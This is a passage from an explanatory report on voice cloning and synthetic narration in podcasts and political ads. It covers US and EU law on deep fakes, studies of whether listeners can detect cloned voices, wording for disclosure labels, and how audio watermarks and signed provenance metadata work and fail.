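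Attack advertisements that use an opponent's voice may help the opponent. In *The Humanizing Voice* (2017), Schroeder, Kardas and Epley found that people thought better of a political opponent's mental capacities after hearing the opponent explain a belief than after reading the same content. This gives some support to The Bulwark's guess that the reading helped Talarico. But the speakers in those experiments were explaining their beliefs, not gloating, and a clone with a flat or smug delivery could have the opposite effect.

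To test the NRSC's defence directly, an experimenter could present the same post to several groups. One group would read it, and the others would hear it in a stock voice, a neutral clone of the author's voice or a gloating clone. The experimenter could then ask each group what the author was like, whether they still held the opinion and whether they had ever said it aloud. A difference between the answers of the readers and the stock-voice group would show the effect of speech in general. Any further difference between the stock-voice and neutral-clone groups would show the effect of the author's own voice.

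### Election law and defamation

By one estimate, campaigns spent more than $137 million on advertisements made or enhanced with AI in the 2026 midterms, compared with $50,000 in 2024 (reported in Shuham, 2026, *AI ad mocks Talarico as Bible-defacing radical. Dems bet it will backfire*). American election law covers only some of these advertisements.

Texas makes it a crime, punishable by up to a year in jail, to publish a deepfake video within 30 days of an election in order to deceive voters and harm a candidate or influence the result. The law didn't apply to the Talarico advertisement, which came out almost eight months before the general election. Even if it had, the fact that the posts were real might not have been a defense, because the statute covers videos that appear to show a real person "performing an action that did not occur in reality", and Talarico never read his posts to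 a camera. Prosecutors would still have had to prove an intent to deceive despite the label. The law doesn't cover audio podcasts because it applies only to video.

Minnesota's law, as passed in 2023, also covers sound recordings and applies to realistic depictions of "speech or conduct" in which the person did not engage. A producer could argue that someone who posted a sentence engaged in that speech, but it is harder to argue that they engaged in the conduct of reading it aloud. Dale notes that roughly half the states have some law on campaign deepfakes and that many only require disclosure. A separate federal rule covers automated phone calls. Since 2024, the Federal Communications Commission has treated AI voices as artificial voices, so calls that use them generally require the recipient's prior consent, regardless of content.

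Defamation law is less help to the person quoted, because a claim requires a false statement. The most relevant American case is *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine* (1991), about a journalist who allegedly altered quotations from an interview. The Supreme Court held that altering someone's words doesn't make a quotation false unless the change materially alters the meaning. It also recognised that a quotation can harm someone by suggesting an attitude they don't hold.

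On that reasoning, the invented "So true, so true" is easier to challenge than any of the real posts. Talarico would still have to show that it damaged his reputation and, because he is a public figure, that the committee knew it was conveying something false or recklessly ignored that possibility. The committee would point to the label and the words "dramatic reading". An author would have almost no grounds to sue over a complete reading in a neutral tone.

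Voice rights, such as those in Tennessee's ELVIS Act, don't depend on whether the words are true, so they apply in much the same way whether a clone reads a real post or an invented confession.

### If the essayist's clone reads the essay

Suppose Ruth Keane agrees to let the forum podcast use a clone of her voice to read an essay she wrote in 2019. The clone should speak only her published words. Even "Hello, I'm Ruth Keane" would be invented speech, so the narrator should speak the greeting, the introduction and any links between passages.

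The narrator should also give the date, explain that the voice is synthetic and, if Keane has approved the reading, say so. Her approval should cover the finished audio, so that the producer can regenerate any sentence she thinks the software has misread. If the episode includes only part of the essay, the passages should stay in their original order, and the narrator should mention any cut that affects the meaning.

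If Keane can't listen before publication, a stock voice is the better choice. It may still stress the wrong word, but listeners are less likely to think she did. If she has changed her mind since 2019, she may want the narrator to say so before the essay begins.

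## Telling listeners that a voice is synthetic

If Ruth Keane's voice clone reads her essay without an introduction, most listeners will probably assume that she recorded it. Whether a label would correct them depends on what it says, when they hear it and how much weight they give it.

### Can people hear the difference?

In *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025) played 120 short recordings to 50 people in the UK. A third of the recordings were of real people, a third were of clones of those people's voices, and a third were of synthetic voices that copied no particular person. Listeners called the real voices human 72% of the time, the clones 70% and the other synthetic voices 39%. The cloning software needed only about four minutes of speech from each person. The researchers ran this test in October 2024, so it is weak evidence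 about newer software.

These results suggest that stock voices are easier to spot than clones. That may not hold for stock voices based on real people, which companies make in a way that is closer to cloning.

Müller and Choong (2026), in *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, collected 35,532 judgments from 1,768 people who played an online guessing game. Players correctly identified 71.2% of the synthetic clips, but only 61.3% of those from commercial services, which are what a podcast producer is likely to use. Guessing would have scored about 50%. The players had chosen to take part, knew that some clips were fake and learned the answer after each one, so someone half-listening to a podcast would probably do worse. On the other hand, the game deliberately played the most convincing systems more often. (Müller also works for Resemble AI, which sells synthetic voices.)

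Players also wrongly called 36% of the real recordings fake, compared with 27% in a similar study in 2021. Listeners are starting to doubt real voices, so human narrators have their own reason to want synthetic ones labelled.

Listeners did even worse in two smaller studies. Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Tell It's AI?*, asked 22 people to judge 16 clips of scam calls, half of them synthetic, and they got 37.5% right. All the human clips came from two speakers, so the result may depend heavily on how those two sounded. Erscoi and Kinnunen (2026), in *I Hear, Therefore I Trust*, asked 47 people to mark the parts of a recording that sounded artificial, and they did worse than chance on fully synthetic speech. But the scoring was strict, because someone who rightly suspected a clip and marked one moment in it got credit only for that moment.

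Practice may not help much either. *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech* reports that brief training changed listeners' brain responses to synthetic speech but didn't make them better at identifying it. Players of Müller and Choong's game did improve, from 67% in their first five rounds to 71% after fifteen, then levelled off.

A clone can sound human without sounding like the right person. In *VIPBench*, Tang and Groh (2026) had 1,290 listeners compare pairs of recordings of 100 public figures. When one recording was real and the other was a clone of the same person, 59% of responses identified them as the same speaker. The figure was only ten points higher, at 69%, for two real recordings of the same person. In an earlier study, *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) found that listeners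 matched a clone to its source about 80% of the time. The two teams used different recordings and software, so the lower figure in the later study doesn't mean that clones have become worse.

Most of Tang and Groh's listeners didn't recognise the speakers. A podcast that introduces "Ruth Keane" before playing a clone of her voice gives listeners much more reason to think they are hearing her.

### What counts as a deep fake in the EU

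Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(4) of the EU's AI Act has required anyone who uses AI professionally to make a "deep fake" to disclose that it is artificial. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, a set of answers to common questions, says that the exemption for people who make deep fakes in a personal capacity does not cover anyone who regularly earns money from the activity. A podcast producer who sells advertising every week therefore has to comply, though a hobbyist whose podcast earns nothing may be exempt.

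The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), dated 20 July, apply the rule to producers outside the EU who foresee an audience there, including those who post a deep fake on the open internet. The guidelines aren't binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has the final say on what the Act means.

The Commission divides the Act's definition of a deep fake into four tests:

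1. The content closely resembles something.
2. That thing exists, or "can plausibly exist".
3. It is a person, object, place, entity or event.
4. The content would "falsely appear to a person to be authentic or truthful".

The fourth test depends on how the foreseeable audience, including children and others who are easier to mislead, would perceive the content, regardless of what the producer intended.

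A cloned podcast host clearly meets all four criteria. One of the Commission's examples is audio that clones a newspaper podcast's regular presenters and a guest discussing the news. The example doesn't depend on whether the presenters agreed or whether the news is accurate.

A clone of Keane reading her own essay should also count. Her words are real, but the Commission distinguishes truthfulness from authenticity. Authenticity concerns whether content is what it purports to be, including whether a real person took part in making it. The audio purports to be Keane reading, but she never read it aloud. The Schumer video fails the same test, although its defenders were right that the quotation was genuine.

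It is unclear how the tests apply to a stock voice reading the essay. If the second test covers any person who could plausibly exist, a realistic voice might meet it without resembling anyone in particular. The Commission also counts realistic invented personas as "persons". The voice might meet the fourth test too, because a listener who thinks a human read the essay is wrong about how the recording was made.

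There are also good arguments that a stock voice reading an essay is not a deep fake. The Act refers to "existing persons", and a court might decide that a person who could exist but doesn't is not covered. The Commission says that AI voices for fictional characters, in audiobooks for example, are not deep fakes "when there is no deception as to the identity of the narrators". That suggests an ordinary narrator is acceptable if nobody is misled. But an essay has no fictional characters, and the guidelines give no example of a stock voice reading non-fiction.

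Whether a show needs a label may depend in practice on what listeners expect. If everybody knows that the narration is synthetic, the voice doesn't falsely appear to be human. The easiest way to make sure they know is to tell them, and a producer who adds a short label doesn't need to decide whether the law required it.

The Act has a separate labelling rule for AI-written text that informs the public about matters of public interest. It would apply if the producer published on the show's website an AI-written summary of Keane's essay on parking charges. The producer doesn't have to label the text if a person has properly reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. That exception doesn't cover deep fakes, so the producer would still have to label a voice clone even if someone had carefully checked its script.

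National authorities enforce these rules, and anyone can complain to them. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or the lower of the two for small businesses. A small podcast company with a turnover of €50,000 could face a fine of up to €1,500. Producers don't have to label deep fakes they made before 2 August 2026, although the Commission encourages them to.

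### When and how to say it

Listeners have to be told clearly that the voice is synthetic, no later than when they first hear the deep fake. A line in the terms of use isn't enough, and neither is a mark that only software can detect.

A voluntary code, drawn up by independent experts and published by the EU's AI Office on 10 June 2026, gives more detailed instructions. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* explains that the code adds no duties to those in the Act. Producers who sign it get a recognised way to show that they comply with the Act, while those who do not sign must show this by other means and may get more questions from the authorities.

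Signatories agree to start audio recordings with a short spoken disclaimer in plain language, either in the language of the recording or in English. In long recordings they repeat it at regular intervals where appropriate, and at least after interruptions such as advertisements. If the listener has a screen, a visible "AI" label should also appear. A producer may use a distinctive sound instead of words, but only while also teaching the audience what it means, so a small podcast would find it much easier to say "synthetic voice".

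The code doesn't set a regular interval for repeating disclaimers. According to Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *The AI Office has published its first code of practice* (2026), the first draft required repeated disclaimers in any audio deep fake longer than 30 seconds, but the final version has no such threshold. For a twenty-minute episode, a reasonable reading is a full label at the start and a shorter one after each advertising break. The producer should also add a label wherever a cloned voice returns after somebody else has spoken.

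The rule is lighter for art, fiction and satire. The producer still has to disclose the deep fake, but can do it in a way that doesn't spoil the work, such as a note in the programme or the description. The code also mentions end credits, but it requires the notice by the time people first encounter the deep fake, so a producer who relies on credits should put them at the beginning.

To qualify for the lighter treatment, a work has to be *evidently* artistic, fictional or satirical. If it is also informative, the ordinary rule applies. A clone of a novelist's voice reading a chapter of their own novel would probably qualify. Keane's essay probably wouldn't, because it informs people about parking policy. A satirical clone can qualify too, but a label doesn't replace the speaker's permission.

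### China, India and New York

China's labelling rules, which took effect on 1 September 2025, address ordinary synthetic voices more directly than the EU's do, because they cover synthetic human speech as well as imitations of particular people where the public might be confused. The national standard allows a spoken notice or a rhythm that spells "AI" in Morse code (short, long, short, short), placed at the beginning, middle or end of the audio. The rhythm is brief, but listeners who haven't learned it won't understand it.

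India's rules, in force since 20 February 2026, mainly regulate online platforms. They require a prominent disclosure at the start of synthetic audio that listeners could mistake for a real person. An earlier draft would have required the disclosure to cover the first 10% of a recording, but the government dropped that requirement.

New York's law on "synthetic performers", which took effect in June 2026, is much narrower. Advertisers have to disclose a computer-generated performer who isn't recognisable as a real person, but the law exempts audio advertisements. It therefore doesn't require a label when an invented narrator reads a podcast advertisement, although it might if the same character appeared in a video.

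A single spoken label at the beginning would largely meet all of these rules. A producer who wants to use a sound or a written notice instead has to check each country's rules.

### Shops and platforms

Shops and platforms have their own requirements. The companies had announced the ones below by 2025, but the requirements change often, so a producer should read the current version before uploading.

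| Service | What it had announced | Where the audience sees the notice |
|---|---|---|
| Audible | "Virtual Voice" appears as the narrator of books that self-published authors make with Amazon's software | The book's page |
| Apple Books | A notice identifies Apple's own AI-narrated titles and explains that the digital voice is based on a human narrator | The book's page |
| Spotify | The description of an audiobook made with ElevenLabs opens by stating that a digital voice reads it | The book's page |
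| YouTube | Creators must disclose realistic synthetic content, including a synthetic version of a real person's voice used as narration | The description, or the video itself for sensitive subjects |
| TikTok | Creators must label AI content that includes realistic images, sound or video | The post |

These notices are all written, which suits someone choosing an audiobook, but a listener whose phone is in their pocket when the next episode starts won't see them. That listener would also miss the written warning that accompanies the Supreme Court podcast *So Ordered*. Producers should therefore record a spoken label even where the platform doesn't ask for one.

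YouTube's rule has the same gap as the EU's. It covers a copy of a real person's voice but may not require a label for a stock voice that nobody would mistake for a particular person's.

### Do labels work?

People can believe a warning and still be influenced by what follows. *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026) reports three experiments that tested this with videos of apparent confessions. In the second, 275 Americans were assigned to watch different versions of a video in which a fictional official appeared to admit taking a bribe. They then rated his guilt from −3 (definitely not guilty) to +3 (definitely guilty).

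| What participants saw | Average guilt rating |
|---|---|
| Deepfake, no warning | 2.14 |
| Deepfake, after a general warning that deepfakes exist | 0.73 |
| Deepfake, after a warning that this video was one | 0.62 |
| Video with the confession drowned out by noise | −0.29 |

The specific warning therefore removed about 60% of the deepfake's effect. Across the three experiments, most people still relied on the video after a specific warning, including people who believed the warning. Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge that the stories were fictional, so some participants may have treated the confession as a clue in the plot. *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* reports the same pattern in two further experiments with a video of a witness making an accusation. A warning made the video seem less reliable but only partly reduced its effect on judgments of guilt.

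The general warning worked almost as well on the deepfake, but it also lowered the average guilt rating for a genuine video of the same confession from 2.18 to 1.49. A podcast that opens with "some voices in this episode may be AI" could likewise make listeners doubt its real interviews, so the label should identify which voice is synthetic.

For the forum podcast, some of this lingering influence is harmless. If Keane's clone reads her real essay and listeners are still persuaded after hearing the label, it was Keane's argument that persuaded them. The label only needs to stop them from thinking that she recorded it. But when a clone says something the speaker never said, the lingering belief is itself the harm, so a label that removes 60% of it still leaves the speaker harmed.

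Labeling written arguments as AI-generated also doesn't seem to make them less persuasive. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) describes an experiment in which 1,601 Americans read AI-written messages about public policy. Some were told that an AI had written the message, some were told that a human expert had, and some were told nothing. Nearly 95% of those given a label believed it, but the labels didn't significantly change people's attitudes, how accurate they thought the message was, or whether they would share it.

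Other researchers have found that labels do make content seem less accurate. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) states this result in its full title, which adds that the broader effects were limited. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) describes an experiment in which an "AI-generated" label made headlines seem less accurate, whether they were true or false and whether a person or an AI had written them. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites 13 experiments with more than 3,000 people in which disclosing the use of AI reduced trust.

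The best argument against labelling an accurate reading is that the label could make listeners doubt the text for a bad reason. It would correct any belief that the voice is human, but listeners might then trust Keane's essay less, even though the voice has no bearing on whether she is right about parking.

Better wording may reduce the problem. The researchers who ran the headline experiment thought people took "AI-generated" to mean that AI had written everything without supervision. Listeners could misunderstand a podcast that announces "this episode is AI-generated" in the same way. "Ruth Keane wrote this essay, and a synthetic voice is reading it" is more accurate and makes clear who wrote the essay. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* also mentions a study in which naming the sources behind an AI-written article reduced the loss of trust, which is another reason to link to the original essay.

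Labelling only some of the synthetic material can also mislead listeners about the rest. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) summarises research in which people found unlabelled items more credible once other items carried a warning. If the producer labels Keane's clone but not the AI-written summary that follows, listeners may take the summary for a human editor's work, so it is better to label both.

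Nearly all of this evidence comes from text and video. Erscoi and Kinnunen tested a label with audio, but it certified the recording's origin and didn't mention AI. Overall, the label didn't change how well people detected synthetic speech. For a test more useful to podcasts, researchers could play the same accurate essay with no label, with the label "AI-generated" and with a label that distinguishes the author from the voice. They could then ask listeners who wrote the essay, who read it and whether they believed it.

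### Three labels for the forum podcast

A good label tells listeners who wrote the words, whether anyone changed them, whom the synthetic voice resembles and whether that person agreed. One phrase can't convey all of this, because "AI" might refer to the writing, the editing or the voice.

For a stock voice reading the whole essay:

> Ruth Keane wrote this essay. We are reading it in full with her permission. The narrator is a synthetic voice, not hers.

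This notice takes about nine seconds to read at 150 words a minute. It leaves out any claim that the voice resembles nobody, since the producer can't check that. If the same voice later reads the comments, the producer can say so here and then simply name each commenter.

For a clone of Keane's voice reading most of the essay:

> Ruth Keane wrote this essay in 2019, and we have left out two paragraphs. You will hear a synthetic copy of her voice. She agreed to the copy and approved this reading, but she didn't record it.

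This notice takes about 15 seconds to read aloud, and the narrator, not the clone, should read it. "She didn't record it" plainly states what listeners are most likely to get wrong, though it may seem unnecessary after "synthetic copy". The notice in the Gabby Petito series needed a sentence like this.

For a generated conversation about the essay:

> Software wrote this conversation about an essay by Ruth Keane, and our editor checked it against the original. The words are not hers. Both voices are synthetic, and neither is a copy of hers. She has read the script and agreed to its release.

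This disclosure takes about 18 seconds, longer than the others, because the conversation differs most from what Keane wrote. Every statement in it must be true. If nobody checked the script or Keane never saw it, the producer should say so. Having to say this aloud may persuade the producer to have the script checked and show it to Keane first.

The remaining case, invented words in a real person's cloned voice, has no draft label. No label makes this audio acceptable unless the speaker has agreed to those particular words. If they have, the producer can adapt the second label to say who wrote the words and that the speaker approved them.

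### When someone cuts out a clip

A label at the start of an episode is lost when someone shares a 30-second clip from the middle. Repeating the label helps little unless it is repeated very often. Suppose the narrator says "You are listening to a synthetic copy of Ruth Keane's voice" every five minutes. The sentence lasts about four seconds, so a random 30-second clip has only about a 9% chance of including all of it. For every such clip to include the full sentence, the narrator would have to repeat it about every 25 seconds, which would take up about a sixth of the episode.

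People who share clips usually choose the most striking passage, and the producer can often guess which one that will be. A short reminder just before it, such as "Keane's synthetic voice continues", is more likely to end up in the clip than one placed at regular intervals. The producer can also publish ready-made clips that start with the spoken label, so that people don't have to cut their own.

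In a video, the label should stay on screen for as long as the clone is speaking, in type large enough to read on a phone, unlike the faint label in the Talarico advertisement. It should name the voice, as in "Synthetic copy of Ruth Keane's voice", and not just say "AI". The spoken label is still necessary, because someone can easily extract the audio.

None of this stops a person who wants to remove the label. A producer who expects people to share clips of the episode widely therefore has a reason to use a stock voice. Those clips can lose their label just as easily, but nobody who hears them will think that Keane recorded them.

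## Marking the audio file so its origin can be checked

Besides labelling audio for listeners, producers and speech services can mark it in ways that software can read. A *watermark* is a signal hidden in the sound, while *provenance metadata* is attached to the file and gives signed information about who made it and how.

### How a watermark works

San Roman, Fernandez and colleagues (2024), in *Proactive Detection of Voice Cloning with Localized Watermarking*, introduced AudioSeal, a watermarking system for speech that anyone can download and use commercially. It has two neural networks, a generator that makes the mark and a detector that finds it:

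1. The generator takes finished speech as a waveform, a list of 16,000 numbers for each second of sound, and produces a second, very quiet waveform of the same length.
2. Software adds the two together. If *s* is the speech and *δ* is the mark, the published audio is *s* + *δ*.
3. The detector takes any recording and gives each of the 16,000 points in a second a probability that it contains the mark.
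4. If the average across the recording is above a threshold, normally 0.5, the software reports a watermark.

The researchers trained the two networks together on 4,500 hours of speech. They replaced random stretches of marked speech with silence, other speech or the unmarked original, so the detector had to learn where a mark starts and stops. They also filtered the audio, changed its speed and added noise to teach the networks to cope with editing. To keep the mark inaudible, they relied on the fact that people don't notice a quiet sound when a louder one in the same pitch range plays at the same time.

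In a listening test scored out of 100, people gave the original recordings an average of 80.5 and the marked ones 77.1. The margin of error was more than six points, so any loss of quality was too small to measure reliably. When one second of a ten-second clip contained the mark, the stretch the detector identified overlapped with the real one by 99%. The detector could therefore separate a human host's introduction from the synthetic essay that follows.

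The mark can also contain a 16-bit message. According to Facebook Research's download page, *AudioSeal*, this allows 65,536 different messages, enough to number a company's models. The message is too short to credit an author by name, since "Ruth Keane" takes 80 bits in ordinary text encoding. It is also more fragile than the mark. San Roman and colleagues tested the system with 10,000 possible messages and a range of edits. It identified the right message for 56% of clips, and chose a wrong one for about 12% of the clips in which it had found a mark. If each message identified a customer, some of those errors would link a clip to the wrong customer.

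Because the generator is public, anyone can add AudioSeal's standard mark to a human recording. The mark is stronger evidence if a company trains its own version and keeps it private. San Roman and colleagues also recommend keeping the detector secret, since people who have a copy can use it to damage the mark with little loss of sound quality. A company can still let the public check recordings by running the detector on its own website.

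### How a signed record works

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group of technology and media companies, publishes the main open standard for provenance metadata. A speech service that follows it goes through these steps:

1. It writes a set of statements about the file, such as which software made it, when, and that AI generated the sound.
2. It calculates a *hash* of the file, a short code that changes if the sound data changes at all.
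3. It signs the statements and the hash with a secret key, and adds a certificate that identifies the company.
4. It stores the whole package, called a *manifest*, inside the audio file.

A listener's software can then recalculate the hash and check the signature. If the hash matches and the signature is valid, the company named in the certificate made those statements, and nobody has changed the sound since. The statements can still be false, because a producer can sign a file as "human narration" when it contains a cloned voice, and the signature will still be valid.

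The manifest often goes missing when a platform re-encodes an upload, converting it into a smaller file for streaming. The conversion software reads the sound and writes a new file, which won't include the manifest unless someone has programmed the software to keep it. The platform has to sign a new manifest that refers to the old one, because the compressed sound has a different hash and would fail the check if the old manifest were just copied across.

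A watermark can help recover a lost manifest. The service keeps a copy of the manifest in a database and hides the copy's reference number in the sound, an arrangement that C2PA calls a *soft binding*. *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* (2026) tested how well watermarks do this. After MP3 compression at 128 kilobits per second, AudioSeal's detector recovered 99.7% of the bits. But AudioSeal's 16 bits allow only 65,536 reference numbers, which a busy speech service would soon use up. SilentCipher, also tested, has room for 40 bits, or about 1.1 trillion numbers, and its detector recovered every bit after the same compression.

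### Logs, fingerprints and audio without a mark

A speech service can also keep evidence on its own computers, without adding anything to the audio. It can log which account requested which text, in which voice and when. It can also store a *fingerprint*, a compact description of a recording's sound like the ones song-recognition apps use. Software can match the fingerprint to a copy of the recording even after compression.

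| Method | The most it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Watermark | The sound went through a particular marking system | Editing can damage it, and someone may forge it |
| Signed metadata | A named organisation made these statements about this exact file | It often disappears when someone converts the file |
| Log | An account requested this text in this voice | Only the service can search it |
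| Fingerprint | The clip matches a recording in the service's database | It can't recognise recordings from anywhere else |
| Detection without a mark | The sound resembles known synthetic speech | It can mistake processed human speech for synthetic speech |

In a dispute over wording, the log is probably the most useful, because it contains the text the customer submitted, which people can compare with the author's original. But a company that keeps a complete log stores everything its customers have typed, including private letters and unpublished drafts.

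When nobody marked or logged the audio, the only option is software that looks for signs of synthesis. San Roman and colleagues tested one such classifier, which perfectly distinguished ordinary human recordings from the output of a speech generator called Voicebox. They then ran the human recordings through a vocoder, the last component of many speech generators. In the hardest version of this test, where software had generated only 30% of the speech in each synthetic clip, the classifier got 70% right and flagged 19% of the human recordings as synthetic. It had apparently learned to recognise traces of the vocoder. Such a classifier might also flag a human narrator's recording if an editor had cleaned up the sound with AI software.

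### Compression, echo and editing

Ordinary compression does little harm to the better watermarks. Brulec, Karawade and Kinzinger (2026), in *Latent Audio Watermarking for Robustness to Neural Codec Resynthesis*, compressed 2,000 speech clips to MP3 at 32 kb/s and AAC at 64 kb/s. AudioSeal's detector found the mark and recovered the full message every time. A podcast host's usual conversion often removes signed metadata but should leave such a watermark intact.

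Watermarks are less likely to survive other changes. Özer, Choi and colleagues (2025) tested four systems against 20 kinds of distortion in *A Comprehensive Real-World Assessment of Audio Watermarking Algorithms*. The table shows the share of recordings from which software recovered the full message at the stronger distortion settings, which five expert listeners had judged audible but acceptable. The last column covers only speech, while the others also include music and environmental sounds.

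| System | MP3 compression | Room echo | Neural codecs | Average of all distortions, speech only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AudioSeal | 92% | 22% | 0% to 65% | 72% |
| SilentCipher | 14% | 45% | 0% | 62% |
| Timbre | 92% | 57% | 0% | 78% |
| WavMark | 29% | 73% | 0% | 77% |

Echo matters because playing an episode through a loudspeaker and recording it on a phone adds echo to the copy. Re-recording also adds noise and the faults of the speaker and microphone, so it could do more damage than echo alone. When Özer and colleagues retrained SilentCipher with these distortions, its result for echo rose from 45% to 95%.

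In *CRAW*, Chernin and Fetaya (2026) used 2,620 clips to test whether audio watermarks survive editing. They set each system to give 1% false alarms and scored it from 0 to 1 (best), counting both missed marks and false alarms. When they cut away 95% of a clip, AudioSeal scored anywhere from 0.10 to nearly 1, depending on which part remained. When they added noise and then removed it with AI clean-up software, it scored below 0.1. Podcast editors routinely use similar software, so a producer could destroy the mark by accident. It is safer to add the watermark after the last edit, or to test the finished file if the speech service added one earlier.

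### Neural codecs

A *neural codec* compresses sound by converting it into numerical codes, then rebuilds the waveform from them. Many speech generators produce their audio from such codes. Özer and colleagues explain that codecs damage watermarks badly because a watermark has to consist of information people can't hear, and a good codec discards that information to save space.

The benchmarks differ on how badly codecs damage watermarks. After using the same widely available codec, Özer and colleagues recovered no full AudioSeal messages, while Brulec and colleagues recovered 48% to 90%, depending on the setting. Brulec's team tested only speech, while Özer's included music and other sounds, and the two teams may have used different versions of AudioSeal. Neither difference clearly explains such a large gap. Both teams found that some codec or setting erased the message completely, so a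 missing watermark is poor evidence that a human made the recording.

Newer designs do better. Chernin and Fetaya's own system, CRAW, was trained to withstand one neural codec and scored between 0.83 and 0.99 on three codecs, while none of its five rivals scored above 0.26. The improvement came with some loss of sound quality. On an automatic measure where anything above 4 is close to the original, CRAW scored 3.99 and AudioSeal 4.25.

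A watermarking system may still fail on codecs that were not used in its training. *Cross-Codec Robustness in Speech Watermarking* (2026) reports more success from training with two recent codecs together. Lee, Jeong and Liu (2026), in *Tokens Change, Structure Endures*, found that a few passes through another codec removed even CRAW's watermark.

Lee and colleagues add the mark earlier, while the speech model is choosing its codes. A secret key makes some codes slightly more likely than others at each moment. The detector converts the finished audio back into codes and checks whether the favoured ones appear more often than they would by chance. Some codes change during that conversion, so the researchers counted these swaps and gave similar values to codes that tend to replace each other. A swap then does little harm to the mark. After eight passes through a codec, they could still detect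 the mark in 80.7% of clips from a conversational model, compared with 8.3% for an older method of the same type. For two text-to-speech models, the detection rates were 84.7% and 99.8%. Only the company running the model can add such a mark, because it has to be added during generation.

A person checking a clip also has to know which watermark to look for. In *VoxWatermark*, Sedaghati, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a general detector on six types of watermark and tested it on three others. It found only 9% of the marked clips in one test and 31% in the other. For now, someone with a suspicious clip may have to try each company's detector.

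### How many false alarms are too many?

Suppose a platform checks 10,000 clips, of which 100 are synthetic. Its detector finds 95% of the synthetic clips and wrongly flags 1% of the human ones. It therefore flags 95 synthetic clips and 99 human ones, so a flagged clip is slightly more likely to be human than synthetic.

The detector isn't especially bad, but the platform has 99 human clips for every synthetic one. Lowering the false alarm rate makes a large difference, provided the detector still finds 95% of the synthetic clips:

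| False alarm rate | Synthetic clips flagged | Human clips flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95 | 99 | 49% |
| 0.1% | 95 | about 10 | 91% |
| 0.01% | 95 | about 1 | 99% |

More generally, if *p* is the share of clips that are synthetic, *d* the share of those that the detector finds and *f* the false alarm rate, the share of flags that are right is

*pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

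The answer depends heavily on *p*. If 23% of the recordings were synthetic, as one survey reported for new audiobooks, the original detector would be correct about 97% of the time.

Large platforms need a much lower false alarm rate than the table suggests. San Roman and colleagues imagine a platform that handles a billion clips a day. If 1% of those clips are synthetic, a false alarm rate of 0.01% would still wrongly flag about 99,000 human recordings every day. To keep false flags below 1,000 a day, the platform would need a rate of about one in a million. *Speech Watermarking with Discrete Intermediate Representations* reports a rate of three in 100,000, which would mean nearly 30,000 false flags a day.

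Most benchmarks are too small to show whether a system can reach a false-alarm rate of one in a million. Brulec and colleagues recorded no false alarms for AudioSeal on unaltered audio, but 2,000 clips without a false alarm are compatible with a true rate as high as 0.15%. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million clips of human speech with no false alarms.

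A platform can also require two kinds of evidence, such as a watermark and a fingerprint match, before it acts. If both methods had the error rates in the original example and their mistakes were unrelated, the platform would correctly flag about 90 of the 100 synthetic clips and wrongly flag about one human clip. In practice, some recordings would probably cause errors in both methods. A flag from only one method is enough reason to look more closely, but not to accuse a narrator of using AI.

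### The EU's marking duty

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act has required companies that provide speech generators, not the podcast producers who use them, to mark the output in a machine-readable form and make it detectable as artificial. The transition period for systems already on the market has also ended; it ran until 2 December, according to Addleshaw Goddard's *EU AI Act* (2026).

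The marking has to be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as is technically feasible, taking costs into account. Orrick's *EU AI Act* (2026) compares the Act with the European Commission's guidelines and the voluntary Code of Practice. The guidelines let a company choose one technique or several. The Code is stricter, and companies that sign it agree to:

- attach digitally signed, time-stamped metadata and also hide a watermark in the sound
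- offer a free detector, with limited exceptions
- tell users whether a result comes from metadata, a watermark or another method
- make their detection systems work with other companies' by 2 February 2027

Under the Code, logs and fingerprints can supplement the two marks but can't replace either one. This makes sense given the test results, because metadata can hold detailed information but often disappears, while a watermark can survive a conversion but holds very little. The 2027 deadline also matters, given how badly Sedaghati and colleagues' detector did with unfamiliar marks.

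Garina (2026) points out in *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained* that companies will initially rely on their own tests because no common benchmarks exist, so "robust" can mean different things at different companies. The gap between the two AudioSeal results shows how much can depend on who runs the test.

The duty in Article 50(2) doesn't apply to systems that don't substantially alter the user's input or its meaning. A company might argue that this exempts all text-to-speech, because a word-for-word reading keeps the meaning of the text. The argument is weak for cloned voices. According to Orrick's summary, the guidelines apply the duty to realistic speech in a specific person's voice. They separately exempt customised voices for people who need help to communicate, as long as the software doesn't change the meaning, and that exemption would hardly be necessary if every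 accurate reading were already exempt. The argument is stronger for a company that offers only stock voices.

The duty has applied to older systems for only a few days, so it is too early to judge compliance from enforcement. Some companies were marking or tracing their audio long before the deadline. Google puts its SynthID watermark in NotebookLM's podcasts, and since 2023 ElevenLabs has offered a tool that checks whether a clip was made with its software. These measures show that marking is practical, but they don't establish that either company meets the Code's standard.

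A producer can check a supplier in a few minutes by generating a short clip, opening it in a free C2PA viewer and submitting it to the supplier's detector. A supplier that offers no way to detect its output probably isn't complying with the guidelines, which require one whether or not a company has signed the Code. Models that people download and run themselves are harder to regulate, because users can often skip the step that adds the mark.

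### What a mark leaves out

Suppose three people use the same speech service to clone Ruth Keane's voice. A podcast producer has Keane's permission and uses the clone to read her essay. A stranger makes the same recording without asking her. A third person has the clone read a reply that Keane never wrote. All three files could have the same watermark and the same signed statement that AI generated the sound.

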